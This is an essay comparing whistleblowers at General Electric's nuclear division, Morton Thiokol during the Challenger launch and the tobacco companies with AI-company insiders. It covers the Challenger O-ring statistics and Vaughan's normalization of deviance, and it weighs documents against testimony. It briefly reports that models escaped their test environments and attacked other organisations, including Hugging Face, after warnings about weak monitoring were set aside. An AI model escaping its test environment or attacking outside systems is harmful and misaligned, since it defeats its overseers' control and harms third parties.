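# Engineer Defectors in Nuclear Power, Aerospace and Tobacco as Precedents for AI Insiders

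## The defectors and what is claimed from their example

An engineer defector is an engineer or scientist who breaks publicly with an employer or an industry over a danger, by resigning, testifying or leaking. Most of the well-known examples come from three American episodes: the nuclear engineers who left General Electric in 1976, the rocket engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and the insiders who exposed the cigarette companies in the 1990s. Since 2024 a growing number of AI insiders (current or former employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models) have issued public warnings. Their supporters cite the older cases to show that such warnings deserve belief. Sceptics answer that the new warnings differ in kind, or that nobody remembers the old warnings about dangers that never materialised.

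### The cases

In early February 1976 Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh, three managers in General Electric's nuclear division at San Jose, California, resigned together to campaign for Proposition 15. This state ballot measure would have stopped new reactors and cut the output of existing ones unless operators accepted full liability for accidents and the legislature confirmed that the safety systems worked. Minor (1976) wrote in his resignation letter that reactors and nuclear weapons presented "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet". Californians rejected the measure in June by two to one. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) records that, a week before the vote, the legislature had passed three milder laws, one of which made new plants wait for a proven way to dispose of high-level waste.

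Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's booster rockets for NASA. Its engineers had worried for years about the O-rings, rubber seals between the rocket segments that stiffened in the cold. On 27 January 1986, they urged NASA by conference call not to launch the next morning. NASA managers pushed back, Thiokol's executives overruled their engineers, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew. Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) reports that Allan McDonald, the engineers' supervisor, spoke up from the back of a closed hearing to tell the presidential commission that Thiokol had first advised against launching, and that NASA later changed its procedures so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team.

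The tobacco insiders came forward separately. Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele studied nicotine's effects on rats for Philip Morris until the company closed their laboratory in 1984, and described the work to Congress ten years later. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of that company's papers, which reached the press in 1994. Jeffrey Wigand, the research chief Brown & Williamson dismissed in 1993, said in a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast in 1996 that the company knew it was in the business of delivering nicotine. In 1998 the largest cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years.

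The AI departures drew wide notice from May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who led its team on controlling AI more capable than people, left the company. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that a handful of other safety staff followed them. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that in June more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter on "a right to warn". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who headed safeguards research at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, resigned with a letter that ABC15 quoted as saying "The world is in peril." Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both companies, quit Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that the two were "gambling with our lives". LampLighter's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*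 (2026) relayed the news that David Robinson had left OpenAI in early October with a call for such safeguards. Days later International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reported a warning from three researchers OpenAI had dismissed that their treatment could discourage colleagues from raising concerns.

Among the older cases, only the General Electric engineers were experts who quit in order to warn, though loose comparisons describe all these people that way. The engineers resigned to campaign. According to Time's *Environment*, they decided in December 1975, held back the news, and arranged the announcement with the president of a citizens' group working for the ballot measure.

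The Thiokol engineers, by contrast, objected inside the company, to the people who had the power to stop the launch. When they were overruled, they said nothing outside it until after the launch had killed seven people. One of them, Brian Russell, told Michigan Public that he still regrets not telling NASA, when the call resumed, that there was a dissenting view. After the deaths, the company ordered its engineers not to talk, and the two who described the call to reporters did so anonymously.

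In the tobacco cases, Wigand had already lost his job, and DeNoble and Mele had been out of theirs for a decade. Williams was neither an engineer nor a scientist, so strictly speaking he does not count as an engineer defector, but an account of the tobacco disclosures would make little sense without him.

All of these forms also appear in AI. Coxon's exit follows the General Electric pattern of resigning with a public statement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes the closest case to the Thiokol pattern. Two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead quickly to keep the release on schedule. Months later the models broke out of their test environments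 and attacked other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Much of the disclosure in AI happens through leaks, without a resignation. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders took safety concerns to journalists anonymously. Any comparison between past whistleblowers and AI whistleblowers therefore depends heavily on who is chosen to represent each group.

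| Case | Date | Form of defection | Evidence brought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric engineers | 1976 | Joint resignation to join a ballot campaign | Professional judgement, no secret data | Voters reject the measure; California passes three milder laws |
| Thiokol engineers | 1986 | Objection inside the company; testimony and anonymous interviews after the disaster | Records of O-ring damage; a written recommendation | Seven deaths; NASA changes its launch procedure |
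| Tobacco insiders | 1994–1996 | Testimony by former scientists, copied files, a dismissed executive's interview | Company papers and first-hand accounts of research | Settlement with 46 states in 1998 |
| OpenAI exit contracts | 2024 | Refusal to sign, press disclosure, open letter | The contracts themselves | OpenAI gives up the terms; whistleblower bills follow |
| OpenAI security e-mails | 2026 | Warning inside the company, later a leak | The e-mails | Models escape testing and attack other organisations |
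| Jacob Coxon | 2026 | Resignation with public posts | Professional judgement, which serving colleagues endorse | A very large audience; effect on policy still open |

### Facts, judgements and effects

The column headed "evidence brought" mixes two kinds of evidence, and most of the argument depends on the distinction between them. One kind is a concealed fact, something the company knew and hid, which a document or a witness can establish. For example, the press revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI was pushing departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) notes that the terms covered even criticism based only on public knowledge. Once people could read the contract, there was nothing left to debate about whether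 it contained the clause. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce it.

A disputed judgement is an estimate of danger on which informed people differ though they share most of the facts. Proposition 15 is a very clear example. *Nuclear Power Plants*, the state's record of the measure, lists one Nobel laureate among the signatories of the official argument in favour and another among the signatories of the argument against. A leaked memo would not have settled that disagreement. The measure's supporters argued that when experts disagree so completely, the decision belongs to the public and not to technicians. Their opponents replied that nuclear safety was beyond the public's understanding.

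Coxon's warning is of this kind. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. The estimate behind his fear was public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still works there, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. For comparison, Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question specified a loss of human control. The new development in September 2026 was that serving Anthropic staff agreed with Coxon, who had just left.

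Challenger is harder to place because it seems to belong on both sides. Before the launch, the engineers and managers had to make a judgement from the same flight records, which included hot gas leaking past an O-ring on a 75-degree day and far worse damage in the cold. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the standard sociological study, Vaughan concludes that the managers had all the information and made a disastrous mistake without misconduct. After the explosion, the engineers' objection became a fact that someone could hide. A NASA witness left it out of his public testimony, and four senior launch officials said that nobody had told them of it before the launch.

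The OpenAI e-mails likewise show that executives received a warning and set it aside. That fact matters in court, even though whether the monitoring was good enough had been a matter of opinion. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, expects the story to be the first exhibit if anyone sues the company over the attacks. A lawsuit could bring out more such messages through discovery, in which one party can compel the other to hand over internal documents.

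A warning can also have two kinds of effect, persuasive and policy. A persuasive effect is a change in what the public or officials believe that can be traced to the warning. McDonald's interruption had a persuasive effect on the commission, which had just heard from a NASA manager that everyone on the call saw no problem with the cold. Within days it was taking testimony from the engineers, and it later faulted the failure to heed them. A policy effect is a change in law, regulation, court orders or company practice that can be traced to the warning. OpenAI's retreat from its exit contracts is a simple example.

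"Traced to" is the hardest part of both definitions to satisfy, and attention is a poor substitute for it. Congress examined the General Electric engineers' charges in hearings whose published record, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), runs to 1,797 pages, but four months later two-thirds of California's voters sided with the industry. By paddo's count in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times the figure for Leike's resignation. Neither the page count nor the view count measures how many people changed their minds.

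It is also hard to tell how much the defectors influenced laws. California's three nuclear statutes of June 1976 came after the resignations, but also in the last week of a large campaign that had begun before the engineers joined it. The statutes may even have helped to defeat Proposition 15 by reassuring undecided voters. AIWI credits the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement, with influencing several bills, including a California AI law of September 2025 that protects whistleblowers. That is plausible, but AIWI advocates for people in Kokotajlo's position, and "influencing" is vague.

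### Four views of the precedents

A warning is vindicated when later events or evidence show that it was right in substance. The Thiokol engineers were vindicated when Challenger broke up little more than a minute after launch, and the cigarette companies' own papers vindicated the tobacco insiders over some years. People still argue about whether the General Electric three were vindicated. The base rate is the share of all warnings of a given kind, including the forgotten ones, that prove right. No one has a good figure for it in any of these industries. There are four main views of what the precedents teach.

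- Insiders know first: the people who build a technology see its dangers before anyone else can, so their alarm is itself evidence and officials should act on it before the accident.
- Documents outweigh witnesses: company papers beat the tobacco industry where testimony alone had not, so a warning without documents behind it will change little.
- AI insiders offer only a disputed forecast: like the General Electric engineers, they bring an estimate that equally informed colleagues can reject, and their having worked inside does not settle who is right.
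- The precedents were picked because they were vindicated: people remember the warnings that came true, so the famous cases cannot show how often such warnings are right.

The most common belief voiced after a resignation is that insiders know first. Abdul El-Sayed, then a candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, drew that inference within a day of Coxon's posts. "Most tech geeks don't resign from their roles" over such a fear, he said, in a remark quoted at the top of Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Lawfare had similarly argued that Sutskever and Leike had no obvious need to exaggerate the danger to protect their careers, because their skills went well beyond safety work.

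Defectors appeal to people partly because of what they give up. In 1976 the consumer advocate Nader, in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, stressed that the nuclear engineers had risked comfortable careers, and half a century later Mills led with the news that Coxon had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Such a sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Time made this distinction in 1976, when it acknowledged that no one doubted the General Electric engineers' sincerity but wrote that they had presented no new arguments.

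Unlike the other three claims, the claim that the precedents were selectively picked concerns the list of cases itself, whatever anyone concludes from them. Fortune (2024), in an essay by people who work with whistleblowers, noted that the public mostly thinks of the whistleblowers it has seen in films and news stories, including those from Big Tobacco, however many others come forward in a given year.

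The remaining three are less opposed than they look. Someone could accept that the Thiokol engineers knew more than anyone about how a rubber seal behaved at a given temperature, and that the two OpenAI employees knew whether anyone was watching the test machines. The same person could still doubt that working at an AI company gives someone special insight into what the technology will do to the world in ten years.

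## The Challenger engineers and the view that insiders know first

People who argue for heeding AI insiders usually start with what those insiders can see. The consumer group Public Citizen responded to Coxon's resignation with *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch After Dire Warnings* (2026). In it, J.B. Branch, who directs the group's AI policy work, described the researchers raising the alarm as those "with the most intimate knowledge of how this technology works". Branch wanted people to believe them and asked why Congress was not listening.

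Inside knowledge matters partly because managers do not always act on it, and the argument needs to explain why. *Reflections on safety* (2024), an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer who now develops risk standards for AI, attributes this to schedule pressure. NASA had to fly often to justify what the shuttle had cost, and the essay compares that pressure to the race to train new models. It draws on Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, who wrote that officials under a tight timetable change the safety criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so that flights can still go ahead. Feynman also found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5.

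Managers also tend to hear of the first signs of trouble second-hand, and they have to answer for delays. Proponents of this view argue that an insider's warning deserves action even though it may be wrong, because a delay usually does far less harm than a disaster.

### The joint and the cold

Thiokol shipped each booster to Florida in segments. Two O-rings, each a quarter of an inch thick and nearly 38 feet around, sealed each joint between segments. The inner ring had to hold back the burning gas, and the outer one was a backup. At ignition, the pressure inside the rocket pushed on a layer of putty, which compressed the air in front of it. That air was supposed to force the inner ring into the gap between the metal parts and close it.

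Some engineers recognised the flaw in the joint's design nine years before the accident. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), a 1977 test showed that pressure bent the two sides of the joint apart, although Thiokol had calculated that it would press them together. The ring therefore had to spring outwards fast enough to follow the moving metal, and the backup ring could lose contact. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, reported that year that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers did not think the test showed a serious problem. In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the joint had no dependable backup, but shuttle flights continued.

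Cold made the joint less likely to seal because stiff rubber springs back slowly. Thiokol measured this in 1985 by squeezing a ring between two plates and then moving the plates apart at roughly the speed of the joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The joint had only a fraction of a second to seal. The chance that the backup ring would work began to fall after 0.17 seconds and was slight after 0.33 seconds. The test left out the gas pressure that helps push a ring into place, which may be why rings had sealed in flight at temperatures where the test suggested that they would not.

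Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, became alarmed after a flight in January 1985 that launched following several days of exceptional cold in Florida. Its O-rings were at about 53°F (12°C). When he inspected the recovered boosters, he found that hot gas had passed the inner ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it black. Engineers use the term "blow-by" for gas rushing past a ring that has not yet sealed. On a flight that April, the inner ring of a different joint, in the nozzle, never sealed, and the gas began to erode the backup ring.

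On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering. He called the policy of flying "without fear of failure" a mistake, and warned that if the same thing happened in one of the joints between segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. He wrote that a failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order-loss of human life". He asked for a team to work on the problem, and Lund announced one in August. By October Robert Ebeling, another of the engineers, had opened a progress report with "HELP!" and complained that the company was delaying the team "by every possible means".

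Few people elsewhere knew how serious this was. John Young, who headed NASA's astronaut office, told the Rogers Commission that the joint contained "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". Even the crews who would ride on the boosters lacked information that a small group in Utah and Alabama had. To this extent, the case strongly supports the insider argument.

### The teleconference of 27 January

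The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Ebeling called his colleagues together in the early afternoon, and by evening they had faxed 13 charts to NASA, some handwritten. Lund presented their conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Tufte, a specialist in displaying statistics, notes in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that in 12 years Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch. A warning should carry more weight than usual when it comes from people who so rarely give one.

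The engineers chose 53°F because it was the coldest temperature at which the rings had flown. They had not calculated that the joint would fail below it, and they did not know what would happen there. Boisjoly later testified to the Rogers Commission that when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he could not. He knew only that a colder launch was "away from goodness in the current data base". Someone on the line pointed out that gas had also blown past the rings on a flight the previous October, when they were at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the gas had left far more soot in the cold, and that he had been trying to get better data for months.

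George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project there, objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule. He said the shuttle might not fly until April if the rule applied.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Arnold Thompson, one of the engineers, sketched the joint for them on a notepad, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both gave up when they saw that no one would listen. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision among themselves. Lund later said that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall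 that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

The engineers had evidence of a higher risk, but NASA wanted proof that the seals would fail, which nobody could have provided. At a hearing, Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that even if he had proved that all the seals would fail, he would have been wrong, because only one joint failed on the fatal flight and the other five held.

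At about 11 p.m., Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol manager in charge of the boosters, came back on the line and recommended launching. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *40 years later, a new look at lessons from the Challenger disaster* (2026) quotes his memoir: "I told Mulloy that I would not sign that recommendation". Kilminster signed it in Utah. Mulloy testified that he knew nothing of anyone asking McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster signed all such papers anyway. There is no doubt that McDonald kept arguing after the call. He told the NASA officials that he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry if anything went wrong. He also cited the ice on the launch pad and the rough seas facing the ships meant to recover the boosters as reasons to wait.

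### The statistics of the flight record

Much of the dispute that night was about whether temperature mattered at all. Simonoff (1999) lists the joint temperature and number of damaged rings for 23 earlier flights, and grouping the flights makes the pattern easy to see.

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damaged O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

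If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20), or about 1 in 250. This pattern is visible only when the damaged flights are compared with the undamaged ones, which were all warmer than those four. The temperatures of the seven damaged flights run from 53°F to 75°F, and the flights at the two ends of that range had more damaged rings than the ones in between, so on their own the points form a rough U.

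The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley make this point with two plots in a widely taught 1989 paper. In its introduction, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, they write that a plot of the seven damaged flights played an important role in the teleconference. This is doubtful because, by Tufte's count, the charts that Thiokol faxed gave temperatures for only two flights. The participants may have made the comparison in conversation, without a graph. The Rogers Commission did fault the managers for comparing only the flights with damage.

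Statisticians usually handle data like these with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of an event. *Examples and applications*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, fits one to the same flights. If x is the temperature in degrees Celsius, the estimated chance of damage to at least one ring in the joints between segments is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(7.58 − 0.417x)).

The estimated probability of O-ring damage is about 9 per cent at 75°F (23.9°C) and about 75 per cent at 60°F (15.6°C). By the same estimate, damage was practically certain at 31°F (−0.6°C), the temperature at launch.

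But seven flights had come home with damaged rings, because the inner ring usually sealed eventually or the backup held. Dalal and his colleagues therefore also estimated the chance that a joint would fail completely and destroy the shuttle. Their estimate was at least 13 per cent at 31°F and at least 2 per cent at 60°F. By these estimates, waiting for a warmer day would have cut the danger to about a sixth, but a 1 in 50 chance of killing the crew was still far higher than the 1 in 100,000 that NASA's managers believed.

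These numbers support the engineers' recommendation, but not everything they believed. In an unpublished memoir quoted by the Philadelphia Inquirer, Boisjoly wrote that he had thought the chance of a successful flight was as close to zero as any calculation could produce. If the true risk of disaster was near 13 per cent, Challenger would have survived about seven times in eight. The recommendation to wait would have been just as sound after a safe flight, but hardly anyone would remember it.

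The flight record also has limits as evidence. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call the step from past flights to a launch at 31°F an "enormous extrapolation", since no shuttle had flown below 53°F. They argue that logistic regression is the wrong tool for this and propose a method that combines the data with expert judgement. This strengthens the case for listening to insiders. The record could show that cold was bad, but to estimate how bad it would be 22 degrees below the coldest flight, NASA needed people who knew how the rubber and the joint behaved.

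### Tufte's criticism and the engineers' reply

Tufte blames the charts for the engineers' failure to persuade anyone. As Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002) quote him, he argues that the engineers had the right theory but failed to display it. None of the 13 charts set damage against temperature for every flight. The engineers showed blow-by at 53°F and at 75°F and little else, which invited the objection that temperature made no difference. Yet the cold flight had serious erosion of its rings and the warm one had none. Tufte drew the graph he thought they should have shown, which plotted a damage score for each flight against temperature. He wrote that if they had shown it, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

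Boisjoly co-wrote the reply with Robison, Hoeker and Young, so it is partly a defence by one of the accused. Their most important point is that the engineers had tried to get the temperatures of all the earlier launches but did not have them that night, so they could not have drawn the graph that Tufte condemned them for omitting. They also say that he misunderstood the danger. The engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all, and his score combines this with other kinds of damage that might happen to a ring that had sealed properly. They add that the horizontal axis of his graph mixes ring temperatures with air temperatures, which could differ by more than ten degrees.

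The reply shows that the engineers understood their own problem. They were right to look at blow-by, since it happens when a ring seals late, which is what they feared the cold would cause. The reply does less to show that they argued their case well. In their bench test a ring lost contact at 75°F, a temperature at which they were content to fly, and four ground test firings between 47°F and 50°F had produced no leaks. A sceptical manager could fairly ask what was special about 53°F. McDonald himself testified that he could see why NASA disputed that number, but he could not understand how it could accept a launch below 40°F, which he took to be the lowest temperature for which anyone had approved the motor.

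Tufte's confidence that one graph would have stopped the launch seems misplaced, because NASA was asking for proof of failure and a scatter plot would not have provided it. Still, insiders can know something important and be unable to present it in a way that persuades decision-makers. Boisjoly's best evidence was photographs and his own experience of taking boosters apart.

### Vaughan and the normalization of deviance

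Plenty of evidence supports the popular story, in which engineers knew and managers overruled them to protect the schedule. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Michigan Public reports that Thiokol's $800 million contract was up for renewal that year and imposed a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch. The managers remember it differently. Mason told investigators that NASA's comments had made little difference to him, and Kilminster, now 91, said in a 2026 interview that there was pressure but he would not call it the reason he changed his mind.

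Vaughan's explanation begins years earlier with the "normalization of deviance," in which an organisation comes to accept a departure from its own standards because it has not yet led to disaster. NASA and Thiokol had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it did, they studied the damage, decided how much material a ring could lose and still seal, and kept flying. Each safe return made further damage easier to accept. After the nozzle joint leaked in April 1985, Mulloy placed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for every flight that followed.

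The engineers took part in this too, which complicates the popular version. In February 1985 Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature made blow-by more likely and that it might recur on the next flight, but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". In December, seven weeks before the accident, Brian Russell drafted a request to close the O-ring problem, which would have removed it from NASA's list for regular review although nobody had fixed it. McDonald forwarded the request. When the commission's chairman asked Russell why he had wanted to close the problem, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

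Vaughan explains better than the popular version why the shuttle was still flying with that joint in January 1986. She is less help with the half-hour in which Thiokol changed its answer, where the pressure from its customer is hard to ignore. Lund had recommended against the launch earlier that evening, so he did not change his recommendation by slowly getting used to a risk.

Her account seriously complicates the view that insiders know first. Working close to a danger can dull people's sense of it, so the silence of insiders is poor evidence that a technology is safe. Ray's objections from the 1970s also show that insiders disagree, and that Thiokol's own engineers were wrong for years. But her account gives a reason to heed the final alarm. The engineers who raised it had lived with damaged O-rings for years and had repeatedly agreed to fly with them, so their wish to stop meant that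 something had changed.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Boisjoly and his colleagues could point to a specific rubber ring in a specific joint and measure what worried them with a thermometer. NASA had to decide that night, and everyone would know the result within about twelve hours. Few warnings from AI insiders have all of these features, and Coxon's has none. His forecast includes no component to inspect and no threshold below which it would be safe to continue.

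The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about poor monitoring came closer to the Challenger case, because they named a specific gap and events tested their warning within months. Challenger is a better precedent for a warning like theirs than for a forecast about the next ten years.

*Reflections on safety* also argues that NASA did not understand why its O-rings were eroding, just as AI developers do not fully understand how their models work, and that this lack of understanding is itself a reason to slow down. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it does not depend on insiders knowing better. The Thiokol engineers deserved special attention because they understood the joint better than the people overruling them. If nobody understands a model well, its builders have less of that advantage, although they may still be the first to see it misbehave.

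Heeding the warning would also have meant a shorter delay for NASA than it might for an AI company. Thiokol was asking NASA to wait for warmer weather, which might have taken days or, if Mulloy was right, until April. An AI company that stopped training its most capable models because of a disputed forecast might have to stop for years, with no equivalent of a launch to show whether it had been right. People who trust the AI insiders reply that such a test would come too late to be useful. Pike wrote in November 2025 that AI had not yet had a disaster on Challenger's scale, and argued for enforcing safety standards before one happens.

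## The tobacco disclosures and the view that documents outweigh witnesses

Cigarettes kill over decades, so the tobacco insiders never had a single event like the loss of Challenger to prove them right. The companies could say that each study proved nothing and that each former employee had a grudge. People who think that documents outweigh witnesses argue that the companies' own papers ended this defense. A company can attack a witness's memory, motives and character, but it has much more trouble disowning a memo by its own lawyer.

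### The sworn denials and the Yeaman memo

On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. In the passage that made the hearing famous, all seven said they did not believe nicotine was addictive (Frontline, *Nicotine and Tobacco*). The Los Angeles Times (1994) quoted William Campbell of Philip Morris USA: "I'm a smoker and I'm not a drug addict." Under pressure from the subcommittee, the executives also agreed to hand over their animal research.

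One of the seven was Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson. In July 1963 that company's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, had written a memo on how the industry could keep selling cigarettes despite the bad news about health. SourceWatch's *Moreover, nicotine is addictive...* quotes Yeaman as writing that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". He proposed a "lavishly funded" research organisation, which SourceWatch interprets as a way to look concerned about lung disease.

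The contrast is damning. Yeaman's memo shows that a senior man at Brown & Williamson privately held the view that the company denied in public. But the seven men swore to what they personally believed in 1994, and Yeaman, a lawyer and not a scientist, had given his opinion 31 years earlier. To establish what Sandefur believed, someone would have had to hear him talk.

### The files from Louisville and Minnesota

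Yeaman's memo became public because of Merrell Williams, who had sorted Brown & Williamson's internal papers for a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky. On 12 May 1994 a box of copies reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, and a prominent opponent of the industry. Cummings and Pollay recount that the return address gave the sender as "Mr Butts". Glantz (1996), in *Stubbing out the truth*, took this to mean the character who stands for the tobacco industry in the comic strip *Doonesbury*, and put the contents at 4,000 pages. According to PBS, Brown & Williamson later claimed that someone had stolen the papers from its files. In making this serious legal complaint, the company also conceded that they were genuine.

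David Kessler, who then ran the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), described the files ten years later in *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. David A. Kessler* (2004), his testimony for the government's lawsuit against the cigarette makers. They contained decades of letters, memos and research reports from Brown & Williamson and its British parent group, British American Tobacco (BAT), many written by lawyers. One proposal for a public relations campaign included the line "Doubt is our product." One lawyer preferred to leave research to an outside council, warning that a company study that went wrong "can become the smoking pistol in a lawsuit".

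Glantz and his colleagues published their analysis in the medical journal *JAMA* in July 1995. The introductory article, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), explains that they combined the files from their anonymous source with papers from Congress and from a former BAT officer. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995) traces what employees of the two companies wrote about nicotine from 1962 to 1984. A third article, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), describes lawyers' role in choosing which scientific projects the industry paid for. A book by Glantz, Bero and colleagues, *The Cigarette Papers*, then quoted the documents at length.

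*AMA Rewrites Tobacco History* (1995), an editorial in *The Lancet*, called the findings "hardly new", since the national media had reported most of them a year before. That is true, but it undervalues what the analysis added. A company can dismiss one embarrassing memo as one man's opinion much more easily than it can explain away 22 years of similar memos.

Kessler's change of mind is probably the best evidence for the view that documents outweigh witnesses. He wanted to know whether the FDA could regulate cigarettes, and the law defined a drug as an article, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The agency therefore had to establish what the companies intended. Kessler testified that for the first few months he did not know where the evidence would lead, although by then he had heard from several former industry scientists in confidence. When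 he read the industry's papers in May 1994, including Yeaman's line about selling an addictive drug, he knew that "the level of evidence increased substantially".

The courts later forced the tobacco companies to release far more documents than Williams's box held. Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield sued the major companies and obtained their files through discovery. As *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* explains, the 1998 settlement required the companies to release millions of pages, which went to depositories in Minnesota and in Guildford, England. A later settlement with 46 states put the documents online. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* gives the total from all the litigation as more than 47 million pages.

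An archive that large let researchers study subjects other than nicotine, such as smuggling. *The "Ultimate Prize" for Big Tobacco* describes how two of them, Lee and Collin, compared BAT's sales in China with official records of legal imports and found large discrepancies. BAT's staff called smuggled cigarettes "transit", and according to the company's papers, a quarter of its profits came from transit trade with China.

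Documents were also useful when a witness refused to talk. Thomas Osdene, a former research director at Philip Morris, had been one of Victor DeNoble's superiors. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Philip Morris Scientist Invokes 5th Amendment* reports that the Minnesota jury watched 15 minutes of his videotaped deposition, in which he invoked his right against self-incrimination 11 times. The state's lawyers already had memos that he had written or received, so his refusal to answer did not deprive them of that evidence.

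However, an archive contains only the documents that survived. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* warns that the companies had a history of destroying documents, so its findings probably understate what went on. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the judge in its case partly granted sanctions against Philip Morris in July 2004 for losing or destroying evidence, and found eleven senior executives at fault.

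### DeNoble and Mele's rats

The case of DeNoble and Paul Mele shows how much can depend on a single surviving manuscript. Philip Morris recruited DeNoble in 1980 to help find a substitute for nicotine that would have the same effect on the brain without harming the heart. He later testified in the same federal lawsuit as Kessler. In his *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, he said that all the company's nicotine research assumed that people smoke mainly for nicotine's rewarding effect on the brain, and that he never heard anyone there seriously challenge this.

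DeNoble's team fitted rats with tubes into their veins and put them in chambers with two levers, one that delivered a dose of nicotine and one that did nothing. The rats learned to press the nicotine lever and kept pressing it. Earlier researchers had used food to get rats started, which made it hard to tell whether the animals were working for food or nicotine. DeNoble's team did not need food because it delivered each dose in 3 to 4 seconds instead of 11 to 13.

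The team then gave some rats mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and those rats did not take nicotine. Rats given hexamethonium, which blocks its effects only outside the brain, kept taking nicotine. The reward therefore came from nicotine's effects in the brain.

The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted a paper on this work and scheduled it for September 1983. In July the company told DeNoble to withdraw it. In April 1984 a manager told him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals, and he was told that the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. He resubmitted the paper in 1986, after leaving the company, but withdrew it again when a company lawyer threatened action.

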